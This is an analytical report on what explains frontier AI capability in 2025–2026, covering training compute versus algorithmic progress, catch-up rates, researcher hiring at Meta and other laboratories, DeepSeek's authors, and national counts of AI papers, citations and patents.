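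The study's most serious limit for a forecaster in late 2026 is that it left out reasoning models, which have set almost all the records since. Mertens and colleagues excluded them because they had no data on the compute these models use while working through a problem. When they added the ten excluded models, they found that frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

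### What Anthropic disclosed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws from which Mertens and colleagues took their formula for compute. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, reports Anthropic's pretraining loss for every generation of Claude. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training, so lower is better.

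Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities over the past few years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, but he added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

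Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, said many of the models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though he acknowledged that the company cannot see its rivals' training data. Anthropic was then urging regulators to lower the compute threshold for their rules from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, which McCandlish expected to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The figure is more credible because Anthropic had no obvious reason to understate its compute.

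*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the figure applies only to "most" models, so the largest ones, such as Fable, may have used more. Fable 5.2 holds the ECI record, so the disclosure does not establish that the best model of 2026 came from a run below 10²⁶.

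Kaplan's data show capability rising without any improvement in pretraining. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had equal losses, and o3's was only slightly lower, but the three scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Most of these gains come from reinforcement learning, which Mertens and colleagues could not measure.

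### Progress over time and gaps between rivals

Better methods can account for most of the field's progress even when differences in compute determine which developer leads. Suppose two developers use the same methods, which become six times as efficient in a year, and each doubles its training compute. Each developer's effective compute (its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) rises 12-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 72% of that growth. But if one developer has twice the compute of the other throughout, compute explains the entire gap between them.

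On that reading, Kaplan's statement about progress is compatible with the developer with the most compute building the best model. That outcome depends on methods spreading quickly to everyone, and they do not spread completely. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between developers, and McCandlish believes Anthropic is more efficient than its rivals.

The two sources do disagree about progress over time, since Mertens and colleagues found that extra compute could explain the whole improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Most of this disagreement comes from the dates covered, because a study will find that scale drove progress if it stops at GPT-4.5 and the opposite if it starts there. According to Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4.5 used 18 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 11 points higher on the ECI. GPT-5, released just over five months later, used only about three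 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 24 points higher than it.

Kaplan's account is therefore the better guide to 2026, although he did not say how much each factor contributed. The relationship that Mertens and colleagues measured could hold again. In 2025, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to go back to larger training runs once it had learned to scale up post-training productively.

### One training run and a whole fleet

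A small training run can depend on a very large amount of other computing. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released or published between April 2024 and March 2025 cost about $500 million in total. That is about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The rest paid for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

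GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development as a whole probably took more, because OpenAI's research budget grew so much between 2024 and 2025.

Algorithmic progress is partly a product of these experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation for this, which comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

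rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI systems as well as people. If a developer doubles its research compute and changes nothing else, the equation predicts that its methods will improve about 37% faster, since 2^0.45 is 1.37. A tenfold increase would make progress 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are rough, but whatever their exact values, the two inputs depend on each other, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and the chips are of little use without ideas to test.

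METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues in response that the share falls below half after allowing for the extra research compute Anthropic acquired over the same period. If he is right, some of what Kaplan calls algorithmic progress comes from compute that Anthropic used before the final training run.

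The size of a developer's chip fleet predicts the quality of its models better than the size of any one training run. But a developer that learns what works from published papers or a rival's product can skip many of the experiments behind a result and reproduce it at a fraction of the cost.

### Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Two models from February 2025 allow a direct comparison. xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week later. Epoch AI labels both compute estimates "likely", its middle grade of confidence. The table also includes three other models from the same few months.

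| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 | 135.4–140.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.6 | 139.0–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.2 | 133.7–139.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 | 136.9–141.2 |
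| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 | 132.4–138.3 |

Grok 3 used about ten times as much training compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but scored three points lower. The error ranges overlap slightly, so the two models may have been equally capable, but even then the extra compute would not have produced a better model.

The comparison is a little unfair to xAI. Epoch AI's score for Claude includes versions that reason for up to 64,000 tokens before answering, while the Grok 3 score comes from a version without that ability. Grok 3 fares better against GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model either. OpenAI and xAI used almost the same compute, and their models scored within two points of each other, as one would expect if compute determined capability among models of the same type.

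DeepSeek-V3 is a counterexample to this explanation. It was not a reasoning model and came out two months earlier, yet it scored within about two points of Grok 3 and one point of GPT-4.5 with roughly a hundredth of the compute. Its score may partly reflect training aimed at benchmarks, which Epoch AI suspects is more common among makers of open-weight models. Such training could explain a few points on the index but is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference in compute.

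xAI did get results from scale combined with reasoning. It trained Grok 4 on an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and in July 2025 the model scored 147.4, about level with OpenAI's o3. A month later GPT-5 scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. Both of these compute estimates are speculative, but they differ by a factor of more than seven.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Ho and colleagues' method for the ECI yields an estimate of about six, while an older study of pretraining alone, covering 2012 to 2023, found a factor of about three.

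Studies of catching up give much higher numbers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it identifies the first model to reach that level, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through each level's models shows how fast the compute requirement fell. The median line gives a 16-fold fall per year, or a halving every 2.9 months. An average that gives more weight to the better-supported lines gives about 60-fold, or a halving every two months.

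For example, Phi-4 matched GPT-4 on the ECI 21 months later with about 23 times less compute, which means the compute needed for that score fell by a factor of about six a year. Other pairs give very different rates, and Epoch AI's review of the subject describes lines with a slope of 30,000 times a year. Each line is fitted to only a handful of models, so one unusual model can change its slope drastically.

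The choice of starting model also matters, because if the first model to reach a level was inefficient, its successors will look much more efficient by comparison. Critics of the 60-fold figure pointed to Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which were both reputed to make up for weaker methods with scale. Removing the two lowers the weighted average to 44 times a year and leaves the median at 16, so they explain only part of the high estimate. Later models have also had more chances to learn from the outputs of earlier ones and to train towards well-known benchmarks. Reasoning also distorts the estimate, because it moves some of the computation from training to use, where this method does not count it.

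MIRI's author takes these problems seriously and personally expects a rate of about 20 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with a range of 2 to 50. It also gives a reason to doubt estimates, such as Ho and colleagues', that assume all developers have equally good methods at a given time. In one case, the true rate could be up to nine times slower after accounting for differences between developers.

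Better data may have contributed more to this progress than better algorithms. The review cites the billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data, and an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

Some methods also help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, beat the older LSTM design by a factor of 6 in one set of experiments at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP, far beyond the experiments, gives a factor of more than 20,000. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% of the compute in a small run and three-quarters of it in a large one. In such cases compute and methods produce the gain jointly, and an equation that adds up separate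 effects, as Mertens and colleagues' does, has to divide it arbitrarily. A developer with few chips may also gain much less from a rival's published method than the rival did.

### How long a compute lead lasts

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's training compute can match the leader's current model after

log(*k*) / log(*g*) years

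The table gives the delay in months for each estimate of progress.

| Source of estimate | Yearly factor | Rival with half the compute | Rival with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, shared methods | 3.5 | 7 months | 22 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 5 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 4 months | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 3 months | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 2 months | 7 months |

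These delays assume that the rival has access to the improved methods and that its own compute stays constant. If its training compute also grows fourfold a year, roughly the recent trend for frontier models, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about nine months instead of 15 at Ho and colleagues' rate. The leader will have released better models by then, so the rival stays behind by a roughly constant amount of time.

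The catch-up rates apply best to a follower copying what others have done. They are not suited to predicting how fast the leader will advance, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

All the estimates imply that having twice the compute puts a developer only a few months ahead. Ho and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared the models themselves. The top ten models in late 2025, which came from several developers, were within about 0.2 units of each other on the researchers' scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the first model was about four months ahead of the tenth.

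### Fleets in 2025 and models in 2026

The same formula gives a rough test of whether the fleets at the end of 2025 predicted the best models of 2026. The test assumes that all developers devote the same share of their fleets to research, that their methods are equally good, and that progress occurs at Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate.

| Developer | Computing power relative to OpenAI | Expected delay behind OpenAI | Position in 2026 |
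|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 91% | under 1 month | close to the frontier in October, but behind |
| Anthropic | 68% | 2–3 months | ahead in June and November |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 57% | 4 months | 7 months behind in July |
| SpaceXAI | 35% | 7 months | 7 months behind in July |

The prediction is right for SpaceXAI, too high for Meta and wrong for Anthropic. The three developers with the most computing power did build the three most capable families of models, but with only five developers this could easily be luck. The rank correlation between the developers' computing power and the capability of their best models is about 0.7, and roughly one in nine random orderings would produce a correlation at least that high.

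Within the leading group, compute was never likely to settle the order. OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic was worth two to four months at most of the rates above, about the time between one major release and the next. The date of a release can decide who is ahead in a particular month. Unreleased models complicate the ranking further. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186 on its in-house index, against 179 for Fable 5.2 and 176 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a lower pretraining loss than Astra's. (Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as customers receive them, which favours Claude.)

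Anthropic's fleet also grew quickly during 2026, so the figures for December 2025 understate what it had when it trained its later models. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that OpenAI's spending was growing threefold. Anthropic was probably much closer to OpenAI in computing power by November than the table suggests. A forecaster would have done better with an estimate of each fleet's growth than with the ranking on a single date.

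The results of Moonshot, a Chinese company, are harder to explain by compute. Its Kimi K3 scored 157 on the ECI in July 2026, three points above the best models from Meta and SpaceXAI at the time. Epoch AI has no estimate of Moonshot's fleet, but with about $1 billion in annual revenue, Moonshot is very unlikely to run as many chips as Meta. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, came out four months after Grok 4 and scored within three points of it. Training Kimi K2 Thinking took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4.

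### SpaceX rents data centres to Anthropic

SpaceX is the clearest example of a developer whose model quality does not match its computing capacity. Its Colossus data centres in Memphis held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its AI division had used them for some of the largest known training runs. SpaceX then rented much of this capacity to Anthropic. Colossus 1 alone was equivalent to nearly half of SpaceXAI's computing power at the end of 2025.

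The rent of up to $15 billion a year is more than twice what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it may include a large premium over normal prices. Anthropic could afford it because its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Customers wanted to use Claude more than Anthropic's chips allowed, while SpaceX could earn more by renting out some of its chips than it expected to from using them for Grok.

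SpaceX kept pursuing frontier models. It planned to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and by the middle of the year SpaceXAI still had nearly as much computing power as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Yet Grok 4.5, released that July, was about seven months behind the frontier, so having the chips had not been enough to produce a leading model.

Anthropic's willingness to pay so much shows that it badly needed more compute, at least to serve its customers. Its compute and capability both rose in 2026, but its better models had attracted those customers before it got the compute from this deal.

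## How much do a developer's researchers matter?

SpaceXAI and Meta almost certainly had more computing power than Moonshot, yet in July 2026 both had slightly weaker models. Better researchers at Moonshot could explain this. That is hard to test, because no developer publishes a measure of how good its researchers are, and the best researchers tend to go where the chips and money already are. The best evidence is Meta, which had plenty of chips, fell behind anyway, and then spent heavily on hiring.

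### What researchers do with the chips

No developer has enough chips to try every idea at full size, so researchers test ideas in small models and judge which will still help in a large one. If one team is right about one idea in ten and another about one in five, the second team finds twice as many improvements with the same chips.

Preparing data takes similar judgement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI credits this only to pruning, deduplicating and carefully selecting the data. That probably overstates the effect of data preparation, because OLMo's developers also trained the model to reason, and several benchmarks don't measure everything a model can do.

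Engineers determine how much work the chips do. If better engineering raises a training run from 40% to 50% of its chips' peak speed, the developer gains as much as it would from buying a quarter more chips. For a fleet of a million H100-equivalents, that is equivalent to adding 250,000.

Researchers also carry unpublished knowledge between employers. Papers mostly describe what worked, while a person who has spent three years at a rival also remembers what failed, which settings made a large run unstable, and which results did not hold up at scale. Hiring that person is a cheap way to learn from experiments the rival paid for.

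This helps to explain researchers' pay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes Meta's offers of over $100 million for the first year, and reported packages of up to $300 million over four years. A $300 million package averages $75 million a year, which would rent about 4,400 H100-equivalents at $1.95 an hour each. That is less than half a per cent of what Meta Superintelligence Labs had at the end of 2025, so a recruit who made that fleet half a per cent more productive would be worth the money.

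### Meta before and after its recruitment

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it was about five months behind the frontier on the ECI. Llama 4 followed in April 2025. According to The Decoder, it drew criticism for underwhelming results, and people inside Meta accused the company of manipulating benchmarks. By February 2026 Meta was more than 19 months behind. It had released nothing in the roughly ten months since Llama 4, so that model was probably nine or ten months behind when it came out.

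Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, restarted the company's AI work with new people. In June 2025 Meta made a $14.3 billion deal with the data company Scale AI that brought in Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Fortune (2025), a memo from Zuckerberg that month named 11 top researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gave it 52 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks (*Muse Spark*, 2026). Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18, but it was not a reasoning model, so some of the improvement came from adopting a technique that every leading rival already used.

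Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) offers more direct evidence about the staff. It reports that the team rebuilt its pretraining methods over nine months and could then match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. How impressive that is depends on how fast other developers were improving. The older estimate of efficiency gains, for pretraining alone, is about threefold a year, which would make Meta's gain very fast. Epoch AI's best guess for all kinds of training is tenfold a year, in which case Meta roughly kept pace. Meta also had the easier task of catching up with methods that its recruits had seen working elsewhere.

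Meta's position since then depends on the test. July's Muse Spark 1.1 was seven months behind on the ECI. In September, Artificial Analysis announced in *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that Meta had reached the frontier, because a limited-preview version of the model scored 62, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 (66) and Claude Opus 5 (63). Meta then released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. Wang called them "true frontier models" in an interview for Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

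Two weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its index with a harder version, 60% of which uses private questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Muse Wonder scored 44, two points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). Muse Wonder Full came first on one of the nine component tests, which involves professional documents, but its overall score cannot have been above 50.

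The gap had grown from four points in September to at least eight, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models in between. The new tests also separate the best models more clearly, and developers cannot train towards questions they have never seen. Muse Wonder did rank fourth on Arena in late November, but Arena measures what ordinary users prefer.

The hiring probably improved Meta's position, but by less than the jump from 18 to 52 suggests. On the ECI, Meta went from nine or ten months behind with Llama 4 to seven with Muse Spark 1.1. The first gap is measured from a trend line and the second from actual models, so the difference is approximate. A seven-month gap is no better than where Meta stood in 2024, before it spent the money. But Meta now releases models much more often, which by itself keeps it from falling as far behind as it did in 2025.

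Meta also made other changes when it hired the new staff. Kahn (2026) writes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta had spent billions of dollars on both staffing and equipping the laboratory. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company trained the Wonder models at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre that did not exist when it trained Llama 4. The recruits also got a new organisation and the chief executive's full attention, so nobody can say how the old team would have done under the same conditions.

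Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called the departures from OpenAI "theft", but the company released GPT-5 less than six weeks later and set five of the seven ECI records of 2025. Recruitment gives the new employer knowledge that the old one mostly keeps, because the researcher's former colleagues know the same things. It should therefore help followers more than it hurts leaders.

### Laboratories founded by former staff

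If researchers take their know-how with them when they move, a group that leaves a leading laboratory should be able to build a frontier model elsewhere. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, started the company in 2021 and went on to build one. They included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, as well as Kaplan and McCandlish. The table compares Anthropic with three later companies. The funding figures are approximate and include some money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

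| Developer | Founded | Where founders had worked | Position reached | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | First on Arena after 3 years (Claude 3 Opus, March 2024) | over $7 billion by then |
| xAI | 2023 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and others | Level with OpenAI's o3 after 2 years (Grok 4, July 2025) | about $22 billion by then, including debt |
| Mistral | 2023 | Meta, Google DeepMind | 16 months behind in April 2026 | about €2.8 billion by September 2025 |
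| Thinking Machines | 2025 | OpenAI | 9 months behind in July 2026 | $2 billion in its first round |

The two companies that reached the frontier had each raised at least twice as much money as either of the two that did not. Mistral is the most useful comparison because its founders included researchers who had worked on Meta's first Llama model. They had three years to use that experience, but less money for chips. Thinking Machines has had less time, and its result after 17 months is respectable.

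These four cases can't separate the effect of people from that of money, because investors give the most to founders with the best records. A famous team is therefore partly a way to get compute, but it doesn't guarantee a model. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $3 billion within a year without releasing one.

Small companies can also lose researchers the same way they gained them. Meta hired Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, in October 2025, and two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI three months later. A forecaster who rates a new laboratory by its founders needs to check that they still work there.

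### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek came close to the frontier without a founding team from an American laboratory, so its staff are a good test of whether a country can develop such talent at home. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five papers. Their June 2026 update for Stanford University's Hoover Institution covers seven.

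| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| With any US affiliation | 24% | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the authors with a known career had never worked or studied at an institution outside China. Of those in the 2025 study who had been in the United States, 63% had spent only a year there. In the update, 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and those who had stayed longer in the United States were no less likely to return to China.

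Johnston and Zegart conclude that China now produces frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. The numbers support that, but experience abroad looks more common at the centre of the team. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten, or about a third, have purely Chinese careers, compared with 54% overall. Some of the other 21 may lack a career record. The 80 authors with American ties are also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

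Citations are a poor way to spot such a team in advance. The median citation count for DeepSeek's authors more than doubled in a year, partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's own 2025 papers. Before that success, the typical DeepSeek author had fewer citations than the typical author of the safety document for OpenAI's o1, who had 338 according to Stanford HAI. The average for the o1 authors was 4,403, so a few highly cited people account for most of the total. Ranking the two companies by average citations would mainly compare their few most-cited researchers.

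Author lists have other gaps. Johnston and Zegart could not establish a career history for 85 of the 356 authors. A list does not distinguish the person who designed the training method from the person who fixed a server, and it omits anyone the company chose not to name. A young engineer with no earlier publications may look entirely home-grown because there is little record of their career. There is also no comparable study of Chinese developers that did badly. If their staff trained at the same universities, domestic training makes a good team possible but does not predict which company will have one.

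### Counting a country's researchers

National figures for talent are much broader. Stanford HAI uses a database from the company Zeki, which identifies AI authors and inventors by their papers, datasets and models. In 2025 the database included 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany, 34,370 in the United Kingdom, 31,450 in Canada and 18,820 in France. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per capita, with about 110 per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States. The data leave out China, so they can't be used to compare the two countries that build nearly all the leading models.

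The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The country still gains more people than it loses, but its net gain averaged 26 people a month in 2025, down from a peak of about 325 in 2022. The 2025 rate adds 312 people a year, or about 0.14% of the researchers already there. The fall will take many years to change the American total much. It could affect frontier developers sooner if the people no longer arriving are the unusually able ones those developers would have hired, but the count does not show whether they are.

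A frontier team is tiny compared with any of these totals. OpenAI's o1 document had 265 authors, about one for every 830 people in the American count. Most of the others in that count work on things like medical AI or image processing and would not help much with a large training run. Germany has more than twice as many AI researchers as France, but France has Mistral and Germany has no developer in the August ranking. India has the second-largest total and also has no developer in the ranking.

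Companies also recruit across borders. Google DeepMind, for example, can recruit British researchers while its American parent pays for the chips. A large national pool of researchers makes it easier for *some* domestic company to find a few hundred suitable people, but which company gets them depends on pay, computing power and reputation, which the national count doesn't measure.

### AI agents as research staff

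Counting people may soon miss much of a developer's research work, because coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) now do part of it. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. That pace can't last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. Epoch AI's figure also measures the agents' cost rather than how much useful research they do, and a researcher who has ten agents try the same problem may get only one good answer.

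Greenblatt's equation for the rate of progress counts work by AI as labour. It implies that if agents gave a developer ten times as much labour and its research compute stayed the same, its methods would improve about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55).

Agents also increase how much a small team can do. If a laboratory has 200 researchers, each directing agents that do the work of nine people, it has the equivalent of 2,000 workers. A rival with 100 researchers, each directing twice as many agents, has the equivalent of 1,900. Developers can now add labour by using more computing power, but the chips that run agents are then unavailable for experiments.

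This should make headcount less informative and compute more so. Individual researchers need not become less valuable, because someone has to decide what the agents work on, and a good decision now directs far more work than before. Developers also have unequal access to the best agents. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored seven points higher than Fable 5.2 on the company's own index, so its researchers could work with a better assistant than any rival could buy.

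## What do national research counts measure?

Stanford HAI's figures on where AI researchers work leave out China, so analysts who compare China with the United States usually count papers, citations or patents instead. A research count is the number of papers, citations or patents that an analyst credits to a country or an organisation. China leads on most recent counts, with totals ranging from less than twice to six times the US figure, while the United States still leads on a few. Much of this variation comes from differences in how analysts count.

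### How the AI Index counts papers

Stanford HAI builds its publication count for the AI Index from OpenAlex, a free database of papers, authors and institutions. The count includes only English-language publications, and in the 2026 edition it runs through 2024.

A program called the CSO Classifier picks out the papers about AI. It compares each paper's title and abstract with a catalogue of 15,000 computer science topics. First it looks for exact matches with topic names. Then it finds topics that are described in other words, by representing words as lists of numbers that capture their meaning. Finally it drops topics that don't fit with the rest and adds the broader fields that the remaining ones belong to, so a paper that mentions only "large language models" could also get the label "natural language processing". The program found about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, up from 102,000 in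 2013. They made up 41% of all computer science papers in the database.

Stanford HAI assigns each paper to the countries where its authors' institutions are. OpenAlex takes the institutions from the paper or, if the paper doesn't list them, infers them from the authors' other recent work. The authors' nationality doesn't matter, so an American at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing adds to the Chinese total.

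Each country with an author on a paper gets one full credit, however many of the authors are there. A paper with 20 authors in the United States and one in China counts once for each country.

For 2024, China had 17.8% of the total, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. Other countries shared 17.1%. The remaining 39.3% went to no country, because OpenAlex had no usable institution for the authors. (The shares add up to 100% even though some papers count several times, so they must be shares of all credits rather than of papers.)

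The share of papers with no known country jumped in 2024, probably because of changes in the database's records. The American share fell by three percentage points that year, and some of that fall may come from missing institutions rather than a drop in American research. Even so, counting the papers with no known country is unlikely to put the United States ahead of China. To match China, the United States would need a share of those papers 27 percentage points larger than China's, but its share of papers with a known country is 17 points smaller.

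### Why another count gives China twice the share

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts China's share of the world's AI papers in 2025 at 35.9% and the United States' share at 12.0%. The figure for China is twice the AI Index's, although both come from OpenAlex data.

Hung uses a series from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which leaves out every paper whose authors have no known institution. That removes about half of the AI papers in OpenAlex. The OECD also defines AI more narrowly, including a paper on language or images only if OpenAlex also labels it "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning".

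The OECD also divides the credit for each paper among its authors' countries. If a paper has four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France, the United States gets four-sixths of a credit, and China and France get one-sixth each. In the AI Index, each country would get a full credit, which favours countries whose researchers often join papers led by foreign teams.

It is easy to remove the effect of the unknown papers from the AI Index. Dividing by the 60.75% of credits that do have a country gives

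China: 17.76 / 60.75 = 29.2%

United States: 7.29 / 60.75 = 12.0%

The table compares these shares with Hung's. The American figure for 2024 in Hung's series was calculated backwards from the growth rate for 2025.

| Count | Year | China | United States | China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, all papers | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 times |
| Stanford HAI, known countries only | 2024 | 29.2% | 12.0% | 2.4 times |
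| Hung | 2024 | 33.1% | 11.2% | 3.0 times |
| Hung | 2025 | 35.9% | 12.0% | 3.0 times |

The two headline figures for China differ by 18 points. The unknown papers account for about 11 of those points and the extra year for 3. That leaves only about 4 for the division of credit, the English-only rule and the different definitions of AI.

The ratio of China's output to that of the United States is a better number to quote than either country's share, because dropping the unknown papers does not change it. China publishes 2.4 to 3 times as much as the United States on these two counts. Any error in OpenAlex's records affects both counts, so they are not independent.

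Hung's series goes back to 2000, when the United States had 27.6% of AI papers, the countries now in the European Union 29.5% and China 4.9%. China's share rose to 28.7% in 2010, fell to 17.0% in 2015 and more than doubled by 2025. Chinese AI research seems unlikely to have shrunk and recovered that sharply relative to everyone else's, so changes in the database's coverage may have played a part.

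### Citations and the 100 most-cited papers

A count of papers gives a minor workshop paper the same weight as the one that introduced the transformer, so analysts also count citations. In the AI Index, China had 20.6% of AI citations in 2024, Europe 19.5% and the United States 12.6%. The American share of citations is 1.7 times the country's share of papers, compared with 1.2 times for China. This implies that the average American paper attracts about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one.

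Hung finds the opposite. The OECD classes a paper as high-impact if its citations per year put it in the top quarter of AI papers. Among the 11 countries and the European Union that Hung compares, China had about 48% of the high-impact papers in 2025 but 38% of all papers. The United States had 13–14% of the high-impact papers and 15–16% of all papers.

Both results can be right, because a paper with 10,000 citations adds 10,000 to a country's citation total but only one to its number of high-impact papers. The United States could lead in citations and China in high-impact papers if the United States produced more of the few papers that nearly everyone cites, and China more of the many other high-impact papers. The division of credit may also matter, since it gives American researchers less credit for papers they write with large foreign teams.

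In every year from 2021 to 2024, researchers in the United States contributed to more of that year's 100 most-cited AI papers than researchers in China did, which supports this explanation.

| Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

A paper with authors in two countries counts for both. Because international papers are common, the ten leading places together had 155 credits for the 100 papers of 2024. Hong Kong, which Stanford HAI lists separately, had 15. The American lead of five papers in 2024 could be chance, and the list will change as newer papers collect citations. The fall in the American count from 64 to 46 is better evidence that the lead has shrunk.

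Citations measure attention, which depends partly on how many researchers could cite the work. Hung warns that the size of a country's research community, its language and its citation habits all affect its citation totals. If researchers mostly cite people from their own country, a country with many researchers will get many citations even if nobody abroad uses its work.

### Patents and conference papers

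China's lead is largest in patents. Patent offices worldwide granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010, according to the European Patent Office records that Stanford HAI uses. China accounted for 74.2% of the 2024 grants, the United States for 12.1% (down from 42.8% in 2015), Europe for 3.0% and India for 0.4%.

The United States leads in patent citations, with American patents receiving 51.9% of all citations to AI patents and Chinese patents 29.8%. The American figure covers patents from 2010 to 2024, so Stanford HAI's comparison of it with the American share of patents in 2024 alone, 12.1%, is misleading. American patents were a much larger share of the total in earlier years, and older patents have had more time to collect citations.

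Comparing patents of the same age is fairer. About ten years after publication, 44% of Chinese AI patents have no citations, compared with 19% of American ones. Different citation habits may explain some of this gap, since most citations go to patents from the same country.

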